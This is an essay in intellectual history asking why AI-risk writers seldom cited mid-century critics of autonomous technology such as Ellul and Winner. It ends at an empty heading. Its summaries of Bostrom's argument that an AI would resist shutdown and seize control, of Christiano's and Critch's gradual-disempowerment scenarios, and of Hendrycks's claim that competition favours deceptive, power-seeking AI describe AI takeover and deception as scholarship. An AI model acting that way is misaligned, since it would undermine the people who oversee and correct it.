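# Why AI risk writers rarely cited mid-century critics of autonomous technology

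## The critics, the AI risk writers and the missing citations

Between about 1945 and the late 1970s, several European and American writers argued that human purposes no longer governed technology as a whole, and that it now developed according to its own requirements. Their shared claim is called autonomous technology. The best known of these writers is the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. Lewis Mumford, Martin Heidegger, Günther Anders, Herbert Marcuse and Langdon Winner made related arguments. All six are now classic authors in philosophy of technology, the academic field that studies what technology is and how it affects human life.

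A second group of writers emerged from about 2000, arguing that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Most of the early ones wrote about a single machine that outwits its makers. Some later ones described a slower process, in which firms and governments hand decisions to AI because rivals who do so get ahead, until people no longer control anything important.

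That slower story is close to what the critics had said about technology in general. Introducing Ellul's *The Technological Society* to American readers in 1964, the sociologist Robert K. Merton summarised its argument that dictatorships gain power by making the fullest use of technical methods, and that democracies must then adopt centralized control and propaganda of their own or fall behind. Nobody plans this outcome: "no one wills it or arranges that it be so." The physicist Werner Heisenberg, whom Winner quotes in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), thought that nations with no scientific tradition had to take up science and engineering because the nations that already had them had grown so strong. *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff* (Hanks and Hanks, 2015) illustrates Ellul's point with Japanese firearms. Japan's rulers suppressed guns while the country was isolated, then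 resumed making them in the nineteenth century, when foreign powers looked threatening. A standard worry about an AI race follows the same reasoning, with AI systems in place of guns.

Yet until about 2023 the AI risk writers seldom named any of the six, though they did quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had given similar warnings about automatic machines. Winner had noticed similar forgetting in 1977. He found it odd that "one observer after another 'discovers' technology and announces it to the world" when Carlyle, Emerson and Henry Adams had already worried about it.

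### The critics

Ellul taught at the University of Bordeaux. His main book came out in French in 1954 and in English as *The Technological Society* in 1964. It is about what he called technique: "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" at a given stage of development, in any field. Machines are only a part of this. Ellul's examples range from shaving to the Normandy landings, and he thought there was a technique of friendship too. On his account, conscious calculation turns ordinary skill into technique. A traditional swordsmith in Bechuanaland found a good shape for a blade without working out why it was good, while a modern specialist calculates which of the possible shapes is best. Once people in every field look for the "one best means" this way, whoever can do the calculations makes the choice.

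Ellul gave modern technique six characteristics:

- Automatism of technical choice. When measurement has shown which method is most efficient, there is nothing left to decide. In a passage that Winner quotes, Ellul reduces the human being to "a device for recording effects and results."
- Self-augmentation. Technique grows through countless small improvements, made by people who have no view of the whole, and each improvement makes others possible or necessary.
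- Monism. All techniques form one whole with one character, so nobody can keep the good ones and discard the bad.
- The necessary linking together of techniques. Factory machines require a new organisation of work, which requires new transport and new finance, and so on into administration and policing.
- Technical universalism. Technique spreads to every country and into every activity.
- Autonomy. Morality, politics and even economics no longer set its course. "Technique's own internal necessities are determinative," in a line that Hanks and Hanks quote.

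Ellul drew up a somewhat different list in an early 1960s essay, "The Technological Order", which The Frailest Thing's *Jacques Ellul on Adaptation of Human Beings to the Technical Milieu* (2017) reproduces. One item, plainer than any of the original six, is that technique grows by a process that is "causal but not directed to ends." Ellul's explanation requires only that many people each pick the more efficient method, without a villain or a machine with a will of its own.

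How much room this leaves for choice is disputed. Hanks and Hanks read Ellul as saying that particular inventions are contingent (nothing required the personal computer industry to settle around San Jose) while the system around them is beyond the control of any person or group. Ellul denied that he was a fatalist and said he was describing a probable development. An essay in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, reports this defence but finds it hard to take seriously. Ellul's last chapter rather supports the essay, since he wrote at its opening, of the coming technical world, that "it is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided."

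In the same chapter, Ellul considered two ways technicians hoped to regain control. One was to build new instruments that would mediate between people and their technical surroundings. The best example he knew was the "thinking machines" of the day, which he called only techniques of the second degree. The other was to give technology a new goal. But Ellul argued that technicians would accept only a goal they could calculate, so they would have to determine human needs numerically and leave out whatever did not fit.

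In the first volume of *The Myth of the Machine* (1967), the American historian and critic Lewis Mumford described how the kings of ancient Egypt and Mesopotamia claimed divinity and used that claim to assemble huge workforces to build cities and canals. He called such a workforce a megamachine, because its parts were people. In the second volume, *The Pentagon of Power* (1970), he dated the megamachine's first appearance to the fourth millennium BC, along with written records, astronomical timekeeping and organised conquest, and he saw it again in the modern alliance of state, army and science. Unlike Ellul's technique, Mumford's megamachine has somebody at its head. People can also abandon it. The publisher of *The Myth of the Machine* assured readers that our errors "are not inevitable, or immortal", although Mumford thought that escape would take "something like a spontaneous religious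 conversion", a phrase Winner quotes.

In his 1953 lecture "The Question Concerning Technology", the German philosopher Martin Heidegger argued that the essence of modern technology is a way of seeing, rather than a machine or method. He called it *Gestell*, or "enframing" in English, and said that it makes everything appear as stock waiting to be used. A hydroelectric plant turns the Rhine into a supply of water pressure, a forest becomes so much cellulose, and people become human resources. Heidegger thought nobody had chosen to see the world this way, and he doubted that anybody could simply choose to stop. He sounded much like Ellul when he wrote in *Discourse on Thinking* that the forces of technology "have moved long since beyond [man's] will".

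Günther Anders, a student of Heidegger's who spent years in exile in America, published the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man") in 1956. He used the term "Promethean shame" for the embarrassment people feel at the superior quality of the things they have made. Anders thought people had begun to be ashamed of having been born rather than designed for a purpose, like products, which can be replaced part by part and improve from one model to the next. He saw behind this shame a widening gap between what people can produce and what they can imagine or feel responsible for. The atomic bomb was his main example, because a crew can destroy a city with it but no one can picture a hundred thousand deaths.

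Herbert Marcuse, a German-American philosopher of the Frankfurt School, argued in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) that advanced industrial society satisfies enough wants to dissolve opposition. He thought the working class, which Marx had counted on to oppose the system, now had a stake in it. Bohemians and mystics also failed to mount effective opposition, because society sold their protests back to the public as lifestyles. Winner, who discusses the book at length, accepts much of this but thinks Marcuse went too far in calling ordinary-language philosophy, the close study of everyday speech that flourished in Britain, an instrument of conformity.

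Winner, an American political theorist, was late for a mid-century critic. *Autonomous Technology* appeared in 1977, more than twenty years after Ellul's book. He belongs with the others because he settled the term and turned their scattered arguments into one theory, in English and in a fairly sober tone. An AI risk writer who had read only this book would have come across most of the others. Winner used "autonomous technology" as a general label for any view that technology is out of human control, and said he took the notion most directly from Ellul. He built his theory on books by seven authors who, he thought, formed "an identifiable tradition". The seven include Ellul, Mumford and Marcuse but not Heidegger or Anders, so grouping all six critics together is partly a convenience, made in hindsight.

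Winner's main addition was reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means." He gave the example of American college entrance tests. Computers could score only pencil marks in squares, so the tests of the time left out writing, and an official of the testing organisation reported teachers' warnings that schools would then stop valuing it. A tool for measuring education had changed the purpose of education. Winner argued that the same thing happens on a larger scale in whole industries. A big technical system depends on supplies and customers it does not control, so its managers have to extend their planning outward until the surroundings, including what people want, suit the system's operation. Beyond a certain size, such systems are no longer compatible with freely chosen purposes.

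Winner cautioned that no one had claimed that technology had separated from human motives altogether, or that the car drives itself. The driver is still at the wheel, but the relation between driver and car is no longer as simple as people assume. Political scientists liked to ask "Who governs?" and Winner wanted them to ask what governs as well. He was also a sharper critic of Ellul than many of Ellul's opponents, describing *The Technological Society* as "an elaborate hall of mirrors" whose argument no counterexample could refute. He was familiar with computing too, and the colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom he thanked for comments included Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who had written ELIZA, the first famous chatbot.

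### The AI risk writers

The AI risk writers fall into two groups by the kind of disaster they feared. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky feared a single misaligned superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at nearly everything, with goals that differ from theirs. Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, set out the danger in a 2008 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", and then at great length on LessWrong, the website he founded in 2009. The rationalist community around that site produced much of the early writing on the subject. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, had already popularised the term "existential risk", meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its standard form. It argues that high intelligence can go with almost any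 goal, and that almost any goal gives a machine reason to acquire resources and to prevent people from switching it off. A sufficiently capable machine whose designers got its goal slightly wrong would therefore tend to take control, and would probably be able to keep it.

In that story the threat is an agent with a plan. Paul Christiano, who worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, described a failure in which no AI rebels in the first half of "What failure looks like" (2019). In his scenario, machine learning makes it much easier to pursue whatever people can measure, such as profits, votes or reported satisfaction, but helps much less with pursuing the things those figures stand for. Institutions run on the figures do well for a while, but the gap between figures and purposes widens, and by the time it is serious nobody can correct it. The second half covers AI systems that seek influence for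 themselves, which is closer to Bostrom.

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, focused on competition between firms. In "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (2021), he imagined companies that automate their management one after another, trade mostly among themselves and outgrow any company that keeps slower humans in charge. They form what he called a "production web", which keeps expanding until it uses up resources that people need to live, even if none of its systems has that goal. He used the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for any process that reaches the same end whichever agents carry it out. Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave this family of worries its current name in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

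The groups differ only in emphasis, and Bostrom had written about competition as early as 2004. In "The Future of Human Evolution", he worried that unregulated rivalry among digital minds might eliminate everything people value in life. But the difference affects how surprising the missing citations are. Ellul says little about machines that deceive their programmers, so Bostrom's central argument could hardly have come from him. A failure to mention Ellul is much more surprising in Christiano or Critch.

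One case suggests that philosophers of technology weren't reading the AI risk writers closely either. Hanks and Hanks opened their 2015 article on Ellul with Bill Gates's worry about superintelligent machines. They then cited a 2006 work by Bostrom to list him among the thinkers who show a general openness to technology, although *Superintelligence*, his book on the same worry, had come out the year before.

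### What a citation shows

Authors cite earlier work for several reasons. Sometimes their argument came from it. They may also cite a colleague or referee as a courtesy, and they often cite what their usual journals and search terms turn up. A writer with an unfamiliar claim may cite a respected author who once held it, to make the idea look less eccentric. A writer who finds Ellul after finishing an argument and adds him to the notes is acknowledging a resemblance, even though Ellul did not influence the argument.

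Citation counts alone cannot distinguish these motives. *Technique and Control* (Elwell, 2026) gives yearly Google Scholar figures for Ellul's *The Technological Society*: one citation in 1964, 98 in 1989, 116 in 1992, 352 in 2020 and 321 in 2024. Some of that rise must come from the growth of academic publishing. Elwell also warns that any single citation may be a close analysis of Ellul's theory or a passing reference to technological determinism, the family of views on which technology follows its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Still, the figures show that scholars elsewhere were citing Ellul in growing numbers while the AI risk writers were at work.

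A missing citation is harder still to interpret. The author may never have heard of the book, or may have read it and thought it bad. The author may also have picked up the idea second hand, through a novel or a conversation that didn't name the source, or come up with it independently. This last possibility deserves more weight than it usually gets, because Winner conceded it for his own theory. He said one could piece the theory together from the observations of engineers without reading the philosophers. If engineers in the 1970s could reach these ideas by looking at their own systems, people who thought about AI firms in 2019 could reach them too.

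Much early AI risk writing was posted on websites, where authors link to whatever they have in mind and no reviewer asks for a literature survey, so failing to cite Ellul in a post means very little. The omission means more in a long book by an academic philosopher who cites widely in economics, biology and history, since he was evidently willing to look outside his own field.

### Candidate explanations

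Here are six possible explanations for the missing citations, each with an observation that would count against it.

1. Disciplinary distance: AI risk writers came from computer science, mathematics and analytic philosophy, and never met authors whom other departments taught. It would count against this if they borrowed freely from fields just as far from their own.
2. Standing and availability: the critics' books were hard to obtain in English, or had too low a reputation for anyone to recommend them. Equal neglect of the critics who were in print and well regarded and of those who were not would tell against it.
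3. Anti-modern tone: people who hoped for great things from technology had no patience with authors who seemed to hate it. This looks weaker if the same people cited other authors who were equally gloomy about the modern world.
4. A preference for formal models: AI risk writers wanted arguments in terms of players, choices and payoffs, and the critics wrote essays. Frequent citation of informal prose by other authors, on the same points, would be evidence against it.
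5. Failed predictions: the critics had forecast disasters that did not happen, and so lost their claim to attention. The explanation fails if AI risk writers showed no knowledge of those forecasts, since nobody can hold against an author a prediction they have never heard of.
6. Different arguments: the resemblance is superficial, and the critics had nothing that AI risk writers could have used. A close comparison that found the same premises leading to the same conclusion would refute this.

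Several of these explanations could be true together, and some would be hard to separate even with complete reference lists. For example, an author read only in other departments is also one whom nobody recommends. Tone and standing are hard to separate too. Winner admitted that ideas of autonomous technology had sometimes been associated with "virulently antimodern and even fascist" philosophies, and a reader put off by that might call the objection one of tone or one of standing. The sixth explanation, that the arguments share too little, competes with all the others. If it is right, the AI risk writers had no borrowed ideas to credit, and there is much less for distance, tone or failed forecasts to explain.

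## What reference lists up to 2023 show

If AI risk writers passed over the mid-century critics, their reference lists should show it. The table below covers nine texts published between 2002 and 2023. The two by Bostrom are "Existential Risks" (2002), the paper that gave the term its usual definition, and *Superintelligence* (2014). The others include Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, Christiano's "What failure looks like", and two books for general readers, *Human Compatible* (2019) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord.

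The remaining three texts discuss competition, and harm that no single person intends, at greater length. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) described twenty-nine technical research directions that might lower the risk of human extinction, several of them about many AI systems serving many groups of people. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between armies will favour AI systems that deceive people and seek power. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classified the ways AI could harm whole societies by who is responsible.

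The eight critics in the table are the six already introduced plus Hans Jonas, a philosopher who wrote about the duties that modern technology creates towards future generations, and Ivan Illich, a priest turned social critic who attacked tools and institutions that make their users dependent. Four other names serve as a comparison: Wiener, the computing pioneer Alan Turing, the statistician I. J. Good and the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler. An author who cites none of the twelve may have no interest in history, but one who cites Turing and Wiener has at least looked at the period in which the critics wrote.

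| Text | Part searched | Eight critics | Wiener | Turing | Good | Butler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2002) | not searched | – | – | – | – | – |
| Yudkowsky (2008) | not searched | – | – | – | – | – |
| Bostrom (2014) | not searched | – | – | – | – | – |
| Russell (2019) | not searched | – | – | – | – | – |
| Christiano (2019) | not searched | – | – | – | – | – |
| Ord (2020) | not searched | – | – | – | – | – |
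| Critch and Krueger (2020) | reference list almost to its end, part of the body | none found | yes | yes | yes | none found |
| Hendrycks (2023) | opening sections, conclusion, first 87 references | none found | none found | none found | yes | none found |
| Critch and Russell (2023) | whole body, reference list except its last lines | none found | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A dash means no result either way, so the evidence that the critics were not cited comes from three texts, and Critch co-wrote two of them. That is too little to show that the whole field ignored the critics. The missing results for Bostrom's two works are the most serious gap, since so much later writing started from them. But the three texts are a good place to look because they all deal with competition, where leaving out Ellul is most surprising.

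### Places where a critic would have fitted

Critch and Krueger's reference list includes Rousseau's *Social Contract*, patents for shutting down computers, and a history of aqueducts cited in a photo caption. It also includes work by social scientists who wrote about technology. They cite Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, which explains why complicated systems fail even when nobody is careless, Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and a paper called "Safe operation as a social construct". This counts against a simple version of disciplinary distance, in which computer scientists never read sociologists. But the sociology they cite is about accidents and how organisations avoid them, and they cite no one with a theory of technology as a whole.

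Their last research direction includes a story that Ellul might have enjoyed. Alice runs a small business and starts a blog to attract clients. She finds that her competitors pay specialist firms to push their blogs up Google's rankings, so she hires one to do her layout. When she falls behind again, she lets the firm choose her headlines. Each step makes sense for her at the time, but eventually the firm writes the posts as well, copying the style of more successful companies, and Alice no longer has any part in her own blog.

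Critch and Krueger analyse such cases using program equilibrium, an idea from game theory. Each player submits a computer program to act for them, and the programs are in equilibrium if no player would want to replace their own after seeing the other's. They then ask in which roles a human could be one of the "programs" without anyone having a reason to replace the human with software. A footnote citing Ellul would have fitted the story but probably would have added little to the analysis. Allan Dafoe, whom they thank for editorial comments, might have suggested one, since he had published an article on technological determinism in 2015.

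Hendrycks took his theory from biology. In the account he uses, natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He argues that AI systems will meet all three. He expects companies to copy whatever works, and says a system told "don't get caught breaking the law" will often do better than one told never to break it, because it has more options. He also argues that companies and countries that refuse to hand over decisions to AI will lose to those that hand them over. He cites Darwin, Dawkins and the geneticist Richard Lewontin for this argument, and game theorists and moral philosophers on cooperation. He explains in a note that he was writing for a general audience, so he did not need to stick to sources that machine learning researchers would recognise.

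Hendrycks writes in his conclusion that people have lived before with things that are hard to steer, such as cultures, governments and technologies. But he thinks AI is worse because, unlike technology and government, evolution "can go on without us". Readers of Winner would recognize the first point, but Hendrycks names nobody who had made it before. He does give a reason for thinking that earlier writers on technology had described a milder problem, since the systems they worried about still needed people to run them.

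Butler is also missing from the first 87 references, which is odd because the title of his 1863 newspaper essay, "Darwin among the Machines", could summarize Hendrycks's subject. Butler's work is easy to obtain in English, and two other AI risk writers cited him in the same year as Hendrycks's paper. If the rest of the text doesn't mention him either, then Hendrycks left out at least one predecessor simply because he had a theory from biology that served his purpose and did not look for earlier writers.

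In Critch and Russell's classification, the first type of risk is "diffusion of responsibility", meaning harm from AI systems that no one company or person is accountable for. They illustrate it with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. Before retelling Critch's production web story at greater length, they concede that it may seem strange to call an industry a threat to the world when it is so diffuse. They answer that people built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to shut down or even regulate, and that tobacco was similar for many years. They also compare this to some ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees as their only source of food.

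Winner wrote about this same problem of large technical systems reshaping their own surroundings. Critch and Russell support the point about industries with studies of regulatory capture, and the point about dependence with a *National Geographic* article on the ants. These sources suit their purpose and show that they would cite almost anything that helped. They write that continual checks on what algorithms do to society are "a matter for social scientists who study the impact of technology", but they name none of these social scientists. They also call for a new discipline to oversee AI on a global scale, which would combine control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory. Their remark about social scientists is the best evidence for disciplinary distance in the three texts, because they see a neighbouring field and leave the work to it.

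### The ancestors they named

Critch and Russell give a short history of the idea that advanced AI could endanger humanity. It begins in fiction, with Butler's essay and *R.U.R.* (1920), Karel Čapek's play about artificial workers. It then turns to scientists who warned of the danger, Turing in 1951, Wiener in 1960 and Good in 1966. Critch and Russell credit Wiener with raising the problem of getting a machine's purpose right, and Good with the danger that a machine might improve itself quickly and repeatedly until people lost control. The next author they mention is Bill Hibbard, who wrote about superintelligent machines in 2001.

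The history leaves a thirty-five-year gap between Good and Hibbard. Both volumes of Mumford's *The Myth of the Machine* and *Autonomous Technology* were published during that gap, and the English edition of Ellul came out only two years before it. Their omission need not be a slight. The history is about warnings against intelligent machines, and Ellul hardly fits that subject because he thought the "thinking machines" of his day were just one more technique.

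But the paper's subject is broader than the heading. Critch and Russell open by saying that most research so far had looked at a single misaligned system and that this is not enough. They quote Russell's 2019 book, which treated humanity as one party and its machines as another, as an example of the view they want to go beyond. The predecessors they list fit that older view. They list none for the claim that an industry can escape human direction even though nobody in it intends harm.

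*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) is a history of the study of existential risk up to 2020, written by two researchers in the field. It lists different predecessors but also leaves the critics out. It too starts with fiction, going back to a French novel of 1805 about the last man on a dying earth, Byron's poem "Darkness" and Mary Shelley's *The Last Man*. It names Butler as the first author to mention a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines, and Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) as the first story in which such machines wipe out humanity because their values are wrong. Williamson's story is older than anything by Turing or Wiener in the other list.

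After the novelists, Beard and Torres discuss people they call "concerned scientists". Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and in 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Rachel Carson wrote about pesticides, Paul and Anne Ehrlich about overpopulation, and Carl Sagan about nuclear winter. Beard and Torres mention Good and Turing only in the notes and do not mention Wiener at all.

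The chapter's most surprising omission is Günther Anders, who made the atomic bomb the centre of his philosophy in 1956. Its several pages on nuclear weapons do mention John Somerville, who founded a society of philosophers against "nuclear omnicide" in 1983.

Beard and Torres's account of how the concerned scientists worked helps explain which writers were cited. These scientists traced a chain from one cause to one disaster. For example, nuclear war starts firestorms, the soot blocks the sun, crops fail and people starve. When Bostrom's 2002 paper turned the subject into a single field, researchers kept this method and sorted risks by their causes. Technique in Ellul's sense doesn't fit in such a list, because it is not an event, it has no date, and there is no particular link at which anyone could break the chain.

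Bostrom's paper did leave room for the critics' argument. Beard and Torres report that he divided existential disasters into four kinds, called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation develops in a direction that gradually and irrevocably removes the things people value. Such a disaster has no villain and doesn't happen at a particular moment. Yet the field mostly studied bangs. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher on population, complained in 2019 that it preferred "sexy" risks, which arrive suddenly, come from new technology and belong clearly to one discipline. "Unsexy" risks build up slowly, spread across many disciplines and come from ordinary behaviour such as earning a living. Her examples include soil erosion, overfishing and mass unemployment. The danger the critics described has most of the features that she thought made researchers lose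 interest, although she doesn't mention the critics in this connection.

This history is useful as evidence because hope for technology can hardly be why Beard and Torres left Ellul out. They belong to what they call the third wave of the field, which looks at complex systems and is wary of the technological utopias that inspired the first. They also doubt that humanity is bound to build every dangerous thing it can. The chapter does not show whether they did not know the critics well or knew them and judged, as historians should, that the field had not drawn on them.

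In 2009 Bostrom, the best-known AI risk writer, published a chapter in *New Waves in Philosophy of Technology*, a book from the critics' field. The chapter put forward the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technical work effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A philosopher of technology would recognise this as a form of technological determinism, a thesis from the same field. Disciplinary distance therefore cannot mean that the two fields had no contact.

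### Wiener, the exception

AI risk writers do cite Wiener, who wrote in the same years as the critics. He was a mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. They cite his "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", a four-page article published in the journal *Science* in 1960.

Critch and Krueger quote a long passage in which Wiener imagines a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The factory makes so many bottles that the unsold stock may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener argues more generally that the results will be bad when two parties foreign to each other work towards a common purpose that one has not fully explained to the other. Between people, somebody would normally notice and step in. But a machine may act so fast, and so irrevocably,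 that nobody has the information to intervene before it has finished. Wiener concludes that people must then be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want, rather than "a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's passage comes directly after Critch and Krueger's definition of "prepotent" AI, their term for technology that would change the earth at least as much as humanity has and that no group of people could stop. Wiener's machine, which moves too fast for anyone to interfere, is a small-scale version of this. Critch and Russell shorten the passage to six words, "the purpose put into the machine", and explain that Wiener saw how hard it is to align this purpose with what people actually prefer. Their use of the modern word "align" presents Wiener as the founder of the alignment problem.

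Wiener also left a problem that a computer scientist can work on. Critch and Russell describe one attempt, the "assistance game" that Russell and three colleagues proposed in 2016, in which a machine must serve a person's preferences but has to learn them from what the person does. Wiener had advised designers to be sure of the purpose before they switched the machine on. In the assistance game the machine can remain unsure of the purpose, which gives it a reason not to deceive the person, since deception would spoil its own information. Nobody could turn Ellul's view that technique follows its own internal necessities into a technical problem like this, and he thought that engineers' attempts to regain control were part of the trouble.

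Wiener was cited partly because he is easy to quote. His sentence makes sense to a reader who has never heard of cybernetics. To quote Ellul on technique, an author must first explain that the word covers shaving and the Normandy landings as well as machines, and Heidegger's *Gestell* takes even longer to explain. Wiener's article is also easy to find, and Critch and Krueger link to a free copy.

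Disciplinary distance, one of the six explanations, fits this case fairly well. Wiener, Turing and Good were all mathematicians by training, and computer scientists already knew their names. Butler and Čapek are harder to explain this way, since a writer who cites a play has gone outside their own field. Perhaps it mattered only that a work had reached engineers by some route, as famous stories about robots had.

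A preference for formal models, at least as first stated, explains the citations poorly. The Wiener passage that AI risk writers cited has a story about bottles, a remark about fairy tales and no equations, and it is as informal as most of Winner. The evidence still fits a weaker version, in which AI risk writers accepted informal prose as long as somebody could turn it into a formal problem.

The evidence also weakens the explanation that the critics went uncited because of their anti-modern tone. Wiener expected "disastrous results", and Turing wrote that at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control". In a famous article for *Wired* in 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy went further than either and proposed that people should stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. Critch and Krueger's reference list includes his article, and Beard and Torres call it eloquent, so gloom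 alone did not put anyone off. Still, Wiener, Turing and Joy all helped to create modern computing, and nobody could suspect them of hating machines. Readers may have accepted from them what they would not have accepted from a French sociologist with no technical record. If so, readers objected more to the speaker than to the tone, and this explanation is hard to separate from the critics' lack of technical standing.

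Critch and Krueger's preface points to another reason for citing Wiener, which is that such citations lend respectability as well as giving credit. The two were writing mainly for AI researchers and complain that the danger of AI first became popular as "a science-fiction trope", which discouraged academics from taking it seriously. Their historical note then introduces Turing as a visionary and Wiener as the originator of cybernetics. Citing Ellul would have added very little respectability among machine learning researchers in 2020.

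Wiener's case best supports the explanation that AI risk writers rarely cited the mid-century critics because their arguments differed. Wiener wrote about a machine that carries out the wrong purpose, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky did, so he is a natural predecessor for them to cite, unlike Ellul. But this explanation doesn't account for why work on the production web leaves out its own predecessors.

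His case offers no evidence about the effect of failed predictions, but the Ehrlichs' case offers a hint. In 1968 they warned that overpopulation could starve hundreds of millions of people, and famine on the scale they expected did not come. Beard and Torres still include them among the forerunners of the field. A wrong forecast evidently does not keep an author out of a history of existential risk, though it may still discourage others from relying on that author in an argument.

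### What such a sample can miss

The sample has only nine texts, and not all of them had results. The texts were chosen because they are prominent or because the critics would have suited them, so the sample would miss an AI risk writer who cited Mumford in an obscure workshop paper. It also ends in 2023, so it excludes the reference list of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

The texts are also not independent of one another. Critch and Krueger say that Critch formed his ideas in uninterrupted conversations of at least three hours each, and they name eighteen people he had them with, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Russell, Christiano and Ord. Between them, these five wrote every text in the table that had no result, and Russell co-wrote one of the others. If nobody in this circle had read Ellul, eight of the nine texts would lack him for the same reason, and counting them as eight separate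 omissions would exaggerate the evidence. A single reader of Ellul could just as easily have passed on the idea in conversation without naming him.

Christiano's text is a forum post with no reference list, so even a thorough search could show only that he didn't mention a critic in passing.

Searching for names also misses uncredited influence. Beard and Torres list E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" among the stories that interest researchers on existential risk. The story, published in 1909, describes people who depend on a machine to survive and can no longer repair it. Anyone who read it at school met much of the critics' worry long before hearing of Ellul, and would have had no reason to cite him for it.

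## Studies of how separate the research communities are

Critch and Russell left the effects of technology on society to social scientists whom they did not name. If other AI risk writers did the same, they may have missed Ellul and Winner simply because they worked with different people and read different books. Several researchers have studied how separate these communities are by counting joint papers, interviewing members and attending their meetings. Only one, a doctoral student at Cambridge, discussed the mid-century critics, and he focused more on their ideas than on who had read them.

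### Joint papers in AI safety and AI ethics

The largest study, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. AI ethics researchers work mainly on harm that AI systems already cause, such as biased hiring software and wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. A paper counted as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. They labeled each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.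 They then dropped authors with a single paper, which left 4,564.

Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it means the share of co-author links that join two people from the same field, such as two safety researchers, rather than a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. They report a homophily of 83.1%.

The 83% figure should be read with care because 51% of the authors in the network are mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links are with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' links are with other ethics researchers. All three percentages can be right only if mixed authors were not counted as a separate group. In that case, there are about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics for each link between the fields, so 4.9 of every 5.9 links,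 or 83%, are within a field. Roytburg and Miller either ignored the mixed authors or assigned each one to the nearer field. The second is more likely, because two people who have written a paper together can't be purely safety and purely ethics.

Random pairing would put about half of the links between co-authors inside one field, so 83% suggests a real divide. But some of the excess comes from the labelling, because any two co-authors share at least one paper, and that paper helped to label them both.

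Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. Most of these chains pass through a few authors with very many co-authors, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection between the fields is fragile. To see how much of this was due to chance, they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, kept the links the same, and measured again.

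| Measure | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics chains that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Safety–ethics chains that run through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The first two rows barely differ from chance. In any network with a few very prolific authors, most chains pass through those authors, whatever their subject. The third row is better evidence of a gap, though not a wide one. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were within five steps of each other, so they were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

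Most of the "safety" authors in this network are probably not AI risk writers. The safety keywords include "testing", "validation" and "explainability", and the language model's instructions used a method for making chatbots less harmful as an example of a safety paper. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed work in the field, found that this work addresses a wide range of everyday engineering risks, and disputed the idea that AI safety is mainly about extinction. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints and forum posts, where Christiano, Critch and Hendrycks published the texts that come closest to Ellul.

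Roytburg and Miller's study bears only indirectly on philosophy of technology. They trace AI ethics back to applied ethics, critical theory (Marcuse's tradition), and science and technology studies, the social science of how societies shape science and technology. A co-author from AI ethics might therefore have told an AI risk writer about Winner. But Roytburg and Miller did not check whether ethics researchers cite Winner. They chose to measure co-authorship rather than citations because they thought citations were too noisy a sign of influence.

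*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) addresses the question more directly because it examines how AI safety and AI ethics papers refer to each other. It classes 95.4% of papers as disengaged from the other field. Even among safety papers that did refer to ethics, the most common form of engagement accounted for only 6.7%, so most of those references led to no discussion. A single footnote to Ellul in Bostrom's or Russell's work might well have led to none either.

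Ethics papers that mentioned safety were also more likely to attack it outright (5.5%) than safety papers that mentioned ethics were to attack ethics (0.9%). The dispute is partly over money and attention, which many ethics researchers think the fear of extinction draws away from people AI already harms. AI risk writers had no such dispute with the mid-century critics. Ellul, for example, died in 1994 and was not competing with AI safety researchers for grants. The main cause of today's split between safety and ethics is therefore unlikely to explain why AI risk writers rarely cited him.

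### How AI safety researchers learn from each other

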